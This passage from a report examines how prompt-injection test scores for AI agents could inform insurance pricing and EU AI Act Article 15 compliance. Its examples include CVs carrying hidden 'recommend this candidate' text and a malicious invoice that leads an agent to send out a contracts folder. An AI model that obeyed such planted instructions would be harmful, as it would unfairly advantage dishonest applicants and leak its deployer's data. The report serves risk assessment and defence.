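| 300 to 500 | 4.8 | $14,400 |

Evidence that connects a security score to later claims is much better than any test of an agent could provide alone. An underwriter doesn't need to know whether slow updates caused the incidents, as long as companies with low ratings keep having more of them.

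The study has weaknesses as a guide to prices. It counted incidents without measuring their cost. It describes no adjustment for company size or industry, which insurers already know and which may explain part of the difference. The rating predicted incidents less well than four of its components, the best of which measured how quickly companies installed updates. Bitsight had given those components too little weight and planned to use the study to revise its formula.

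Interested parties produced this evidence too. Bitsight supplied the ratings and promoted the result as an independent study (Bitsight, 2022). Marsh McLennan didn't share its claims data, so Bitsight couldn't select favourable cases. The paper doesn't name a funder. The financial data company IHS Markit also reported, in *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets*, that Bitsight's ratings could predict data breaches.

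Agent scores may be harder to validate than company security ratings. A company's habits with security updates probably change slowly, so a rating from January may still be informative in December. An agent's model, tools and guardrails can all change in that time. The Marsh McLennan study also appeared 11 years after Bitsight began rating companies, whereas AIUC-1 dates from 2025.

### How many policies it takes

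To justify a discount for a good score, an insurer has to show that agents with good scores lead to fewer claims. Suppose the true claim rates are 2% a year for high-scoring agents and 4% for low-scoring ones. The number of policy-years needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

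Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the claim rates, and a policy-year is one policy in force for one year. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 policy-years per group. The insurer would expect only 23 claims in one group and 46 in the other.

| Claim rates to tell apart | Policy-years needed in each group |
|---|---:|
| 2% and 8% | About 200 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
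| 2% and 3% | About 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.2% | About 81,000 |

The last row shows why the second-best Bitsight band warrants little or no surcharge. A study of 16,000 company-years is far too small to detect a 10% increase reliably, though the much larger differences in the lower bands are convincing.

An insurer with 200 policies in each group would take almost six years to collect 1,140 policy-years per group. By then, most of the original agents would have changed several times. The insurer can still learn whether the test predicts claims if it records a new score at the start of each policy year, as Marsh McLennan did with the ratings. If the test itself changes, the insurer also has to rescore some older agents.

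Shared models make the task harder. Suppose the policies come in groups of 100 that use the same model, and claims within a group have a correlation of only 0.02. The design effect described earlier is then 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3, so the insurer would need about 3,400 policy-years on each side instead of 1,140. It would also need several models on each side to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the model.

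If AIUC insures only certified agents, it also can't tell from its own claims whether certification reduces losses, because it has no claims from uncertified agents to compare them with. It could instead compare losses from certified agents that did well in the technical tests with losses from those that barely passed, but it would need to keep the detailed results. Or it could share data with an insurer that covers both certified and uncertified agents.

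Pooling would also save time. Ten insurers, each with 200 policies per group, would reach 1,140 policy-years in about seven months, plus the time customers take to discover and report their losses. The insurers would have to record incidents in the same way, and AIUC proposed a common classification to the Financial Stability Board. It covers the source of each failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect and the control that limited the damage. It also includes near misses, which are probably more common than claims and could provide earlier warnings, but an insurer should check that they predict claims before using them to set prices.

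### A price before the claims arrive

An underwriter who has to quote today can still use a score, but the discount should be modest. In the company's own test, attacks breached A 5% of the time and B 8% of the time. If real attacks follow the same proportions, A should have 37.5% fewer losses from prompt injection. If prompt injection accounts for a fifth of the losses the policy covers, with the rest coming from ordinary errors and other attacks, A's total expected losses would be 7.5% lower than B's, assuming the agents are otherwise alike. Because the test left a wide margin of error around the difference, an underwriter might reasonably offer a discount of 3% or 4% until claims data support a larger one.

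Limits on what the agent can do may justify a larger reduction. If the ledger rejects any payment above $10,000 and blocks the agent after five payments a day, and a clerk checks the payments every evening, false payments can't cost more than $50,000 before somebody has a chance to notice. The underwriter can confirm these limits with a few test payments and make them a condition of the policy. The limits wouldn't reduce the cost of a stolen contracts folder, so the underwriter would have to price that risk separately or ask the company to remove the agent's access to the folder.

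## Using a security score to show legal compliance

An underwriter can charge more when a score is doubtful, but a compliance officer has to decide whether a system meets a legal duty. A ranking doesn't show this, because all the products on it may meet the legal standard, or none may. The officer first has to find out which duty applies, who owes it and when it starts.

### Who owes the duty, and from when

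The EU's AI Act places its main security duty on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III).

An agent that only enters invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, but it probably becomes high-risk if the personnel department uses it to filter job applications. The company may then become the provider, because under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on that role.

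The company would then need information that only the original vendor has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the vendor to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But the vendor does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that plans to do so should check for that condition before it buys.

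The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing a system's model is a significant change, so a vendor that replaces its agent's model every few months can't rely on the exemption.

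### What Article 15 requires

The legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It sets no maximum attack success rate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare security scores.

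The paragraph most relevant to agents requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. An applicant who writes "recommend this candidate" in white text on a white page is attempting this. The article's list of attacks includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

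Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. An attack success rate is mainly evidence of prevention. The event record described earlier covers more of these measures, because guardrail verdicts can show detection, stopped actions can show control, and the incident log shows how quickly staff responded.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* (aai-institute) points out that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. This leaves a provider unsure whether a breach rate of 1.5% is low enough. Some vagueness is reasonable, though, because an agent that rejects job applicants needs stronger protection than one that sorts holiday photographs.

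Checklists only partly help. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes to that question even if its system did very badly on the tests.

### The missing cybersecurity standard

Official standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still challenge the system.

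According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one, EN 18286, is in place so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption of conformity that a provider gains by following it covers quality management, not the agent's resistance to attack.

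The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Germany's standards body took comments on it until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as under development. The draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. A vendor that claims in December 2026 to meet "the EU standard for AI cybersecurity" is therefore making a claim about a draft that may change.

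The draft is still a useful guide to what a provider may have to document. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its testing clauses cover the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and the events that should trigger retesting. It counts system prompts and integration settings as part of a system's configuration, so a provider should record them with each result. It accepts that nobody can eliminate every risk, and lets providers justify alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable. A breach rate above zero would therefore not automatically rule out compliance.

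Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards that get enough support at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, with their comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, it could be published quickly, but the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported. The standard would not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it.

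### Who checks the evidence

Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For the others, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, so its own staff will be the first to judge the hiring agent's security evidence.

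The delayed standard matters more for AI in regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amended rules, a manufacturer can do this for a high-risk AI product only if harmonised standards or official common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Neither the quality management standard nor an excellent score from a security company is enough. Manufacturers can wait until August 2028 for the missing standards.

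A manufacturer that needs an outside assessor should check what the assessor is designated to examine. The Digital Omnibus created codes for different kinds of AI and placed agents under AIH 0401, along with other emerging technologies.

### One entry in a technical file

The provider must also keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Suppose the company has turned its invoice agent into a hiring agent. This could be one entry in its file:

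| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Instructions hidden in a CV rarely win the applicant a recommendation (Article 15, paragraph 5) |
| System version | Release 4.2 on GPT-6 Astra, with the system prompt, guardrail settings and permissions in use on 1 November 2026 |
| Test | 600 unsuitable CVs with hidden instructions, in 60 families of ten similar attacks; one try each |
| Result | The agent recommended 9 of the 600 applicants (1.5%) and rejected all of them when the instructions were removed |
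| Uncertainty | 0.7% to 2.8% if the attacks are independent; up to about 3.5% if attacks in the same family have a correlation of 0.1 |
| Vendor score | 7.6% ± 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierBreach; background on the model only |
| Remaining gap | No test of repeated applications, corrupted training data or theft of applicants' records |
| Action | Recruiters read every recommended CV in full; retest in February 2027 or after any change of model |

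The vendor's score can show that the company knew about the model's weaknesses and chose its safeguards accordingly. It can't support the claim in the first row, and the 7.6% doesn't contradict the 1.5%, because PromptArmor tested other tasks with different tools and permissions.

The company still has to argue that 1.5% is appropriate. If 200 applicants a year hide instructions, about three will get a recommendation they don't deserve, or seven at the upper end of the range. That may be acceptable if a recruiter reads every recommended CV and can correct the mistake. It would be much harder to defend if the agent filled interview places automatically, because honest applicants would lose those places.

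A file needs more than one test because an agent could ignore every hidden instruction in a CV and still reveal one applicant's medical history to another. The company would need a separate entry for confidentiality attacks, with its own test and result.

### The model developer's tests

The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure.

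These duties only partly cover what a buyer wants to know. A developer might test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but a buyer would learn little from that test about how the hiring agent handles a dishonest CV. The duty to protect the model mainly concerns threats such as theft of the model's files. A company can put the developer's system card in its technical file as evidence about a component, but the developer's compliance with Article 55 doesn't fulfil the company's own duty under Article 15.

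Official standards for these models are even further away. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and instead recommended a voluntary code of practice. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but gives it no presumption of conformity. Enforcement has nevertheless begun, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

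### Certificates that carry formal weight

A company that wants something stronger than a private score has several options, but none of them yet certifies an agent's resistance to prompt injection and also gives a presumption under Article 15:

| Route | What it covers | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management | Presumption for the quality duties it covers |
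| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | None while it is a draft |
| European cybersecurity certificate | The product and requirements named in the certificate | Presumption for any Article 15 cybersecurity requirements it covers, once the scheme is cited in the Official Journal |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements | The system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies set conditions |
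| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | No presumption |
| Private score or AIUC-1 certificate | Whatever the publisher tested or audited | No presumption |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and improvement. In accredited certification, a recognised accreditation body has checked that the certifier is competent, so the certificate is better evidence of good management than the company's own claims. But an auditor can certify a company that identifies a 10% breach rate, records it and plans to reduce it. The certificate describes the company's methods, and the buyer is still exposed to the 10% breach rate.

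Work towards ISO/IEC 42001 can still save a provider some effort in Europe. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, has an annex that matches its contents to ISO/IEC 42001. Like the crosswalks between risk lists, the annex helps people reuse documents, but it doesn't transfer the presumption of conformity from one standard to the other.

European cybersecurity certificates could eventually help more. The first EU-wide scheme, EUCC, certifies technology products such as smart cards and chips, using an older international method called Common Criteria. But a certificate for a server's chip wouldn't show that an agent on that server ignores hidden instructions. A compliance officer should check which component a certificate covers before relying on it.

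A provider can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and meets its conditions, the AI Act treats the system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. But the provider still has to show the required level of protection in its EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes legal responsibility for the product. The supporting standards are new, and the first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

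A published score could count against a vendor trying to show legal compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the vendor's risk assessment finds that this requirement applies. If a vendor advertises that only 5% of attacks succeed, an authority could ask whether those successes reveal such a vulnerability. The vendor might reply that occasional injection is a general limit of language models and that permissions prevent any harm, but it would need evidence about the whole system to support that.

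### Legal credit in the United States

Some US states give companies legal protection for following a recognised framework, but the protection depends on the claim they face. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through certain methods, such as adversarial testing. An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

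In Texas, running a test can help a company even if the result is bad, because the test may uncover the violation. A vendor's good security score wouldn't help in the same way if nobody used it to find a violation. The law also wouldn't normally apply if a malicious invoice made an agent send out a contracts folder.

Older data-breach laws are more relevant to that case. Ohio gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A separate Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages on similar grounds. In both states, the company has to show that it had a suitable programme. An attack test could help show that the programme worked, but wouldn't replace the programme.

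Old compliance files can be unreliable because laws change. For example, Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defence to companies that corrected violations and followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state has since changed the law, so a company that cited that defence needs to check the current text.

Two memos from the White House budget office set rules for how federal agencies buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies monitor the AI they buy and how vendors notify them before adding new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, tells agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model or system cards, mainly to check for accuracy and political neutrality. These cards often contain security scores, but neither memo sets a maximum attack success rate. A vendor selling a cloud service may also need authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal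 programme for cloud security, and a high leaderboard rank can't replace it.

### When the score becomes an advertisement

Advertising a score also creates legal risk for the vendor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text because its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing.

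A security vendor could make the same mistake by testing a guardrail on one kind of attack and advertising that it "blocks 98% of attacks". Naming the attacks, the version tested and the number of tries would be safer. A company that repeats the claim to its own customers should also check the evidence, because it is making the claim itself.

Broad promises carry the same risk as precise numbers. Also in 2025, the FTC finalised an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which it accused of misleading customers about its security while lacking basic protections. An agent vendor that calls its product "secure" because the model scored well could face a similar accusation if the agent's permissions are carelessly set.

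### Private scores while official standards are late

One argument for accepting private scores as evidence is that the official cybersecurity standard is still a draft more than three years after the Commission requested it. Providers have to design their systems now, and the law lets them show compliance without a harmonised standard. Private testers can also react faster than standards bodies, as F5 does by changing its attacks every month. An authority that ignored all private tests would often have only the provider's own description of its defences, which is usually weaker evidence.

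Official standards aren't free of hidden interests either, and readers of a private leaderboard at least know which company published it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made. The Ombudsman described a complaint in which someone had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the committee that drafts the standards.

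The case against accepting security scores as evidence of compliance is that a provider can report only the most flattering of several scores. An overworked official may then accept a precise number without asking what it measures. If authorities routinely accepted one company's index, that company would in effect decide what "appropriate" means, and could change the meaning whenever it released new attacks. It might also sell the guardrail that providers need to get a passing score. The European standards process is slow partly because national bodies and the public can comment on a draft.

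The objections are convincing reasons not to treat a private score as a pass, but they don't justify leaving private tests out of the file. An authority could accept private tests if the provider discloses every outside test of the version it supplies, including those with poor results, and hands over the results for each attack on request. Providers would then find it harder to pick a favourable score, and the authority could reassess the old results against the official acceptance criteria once the cybersecurity standard is final.
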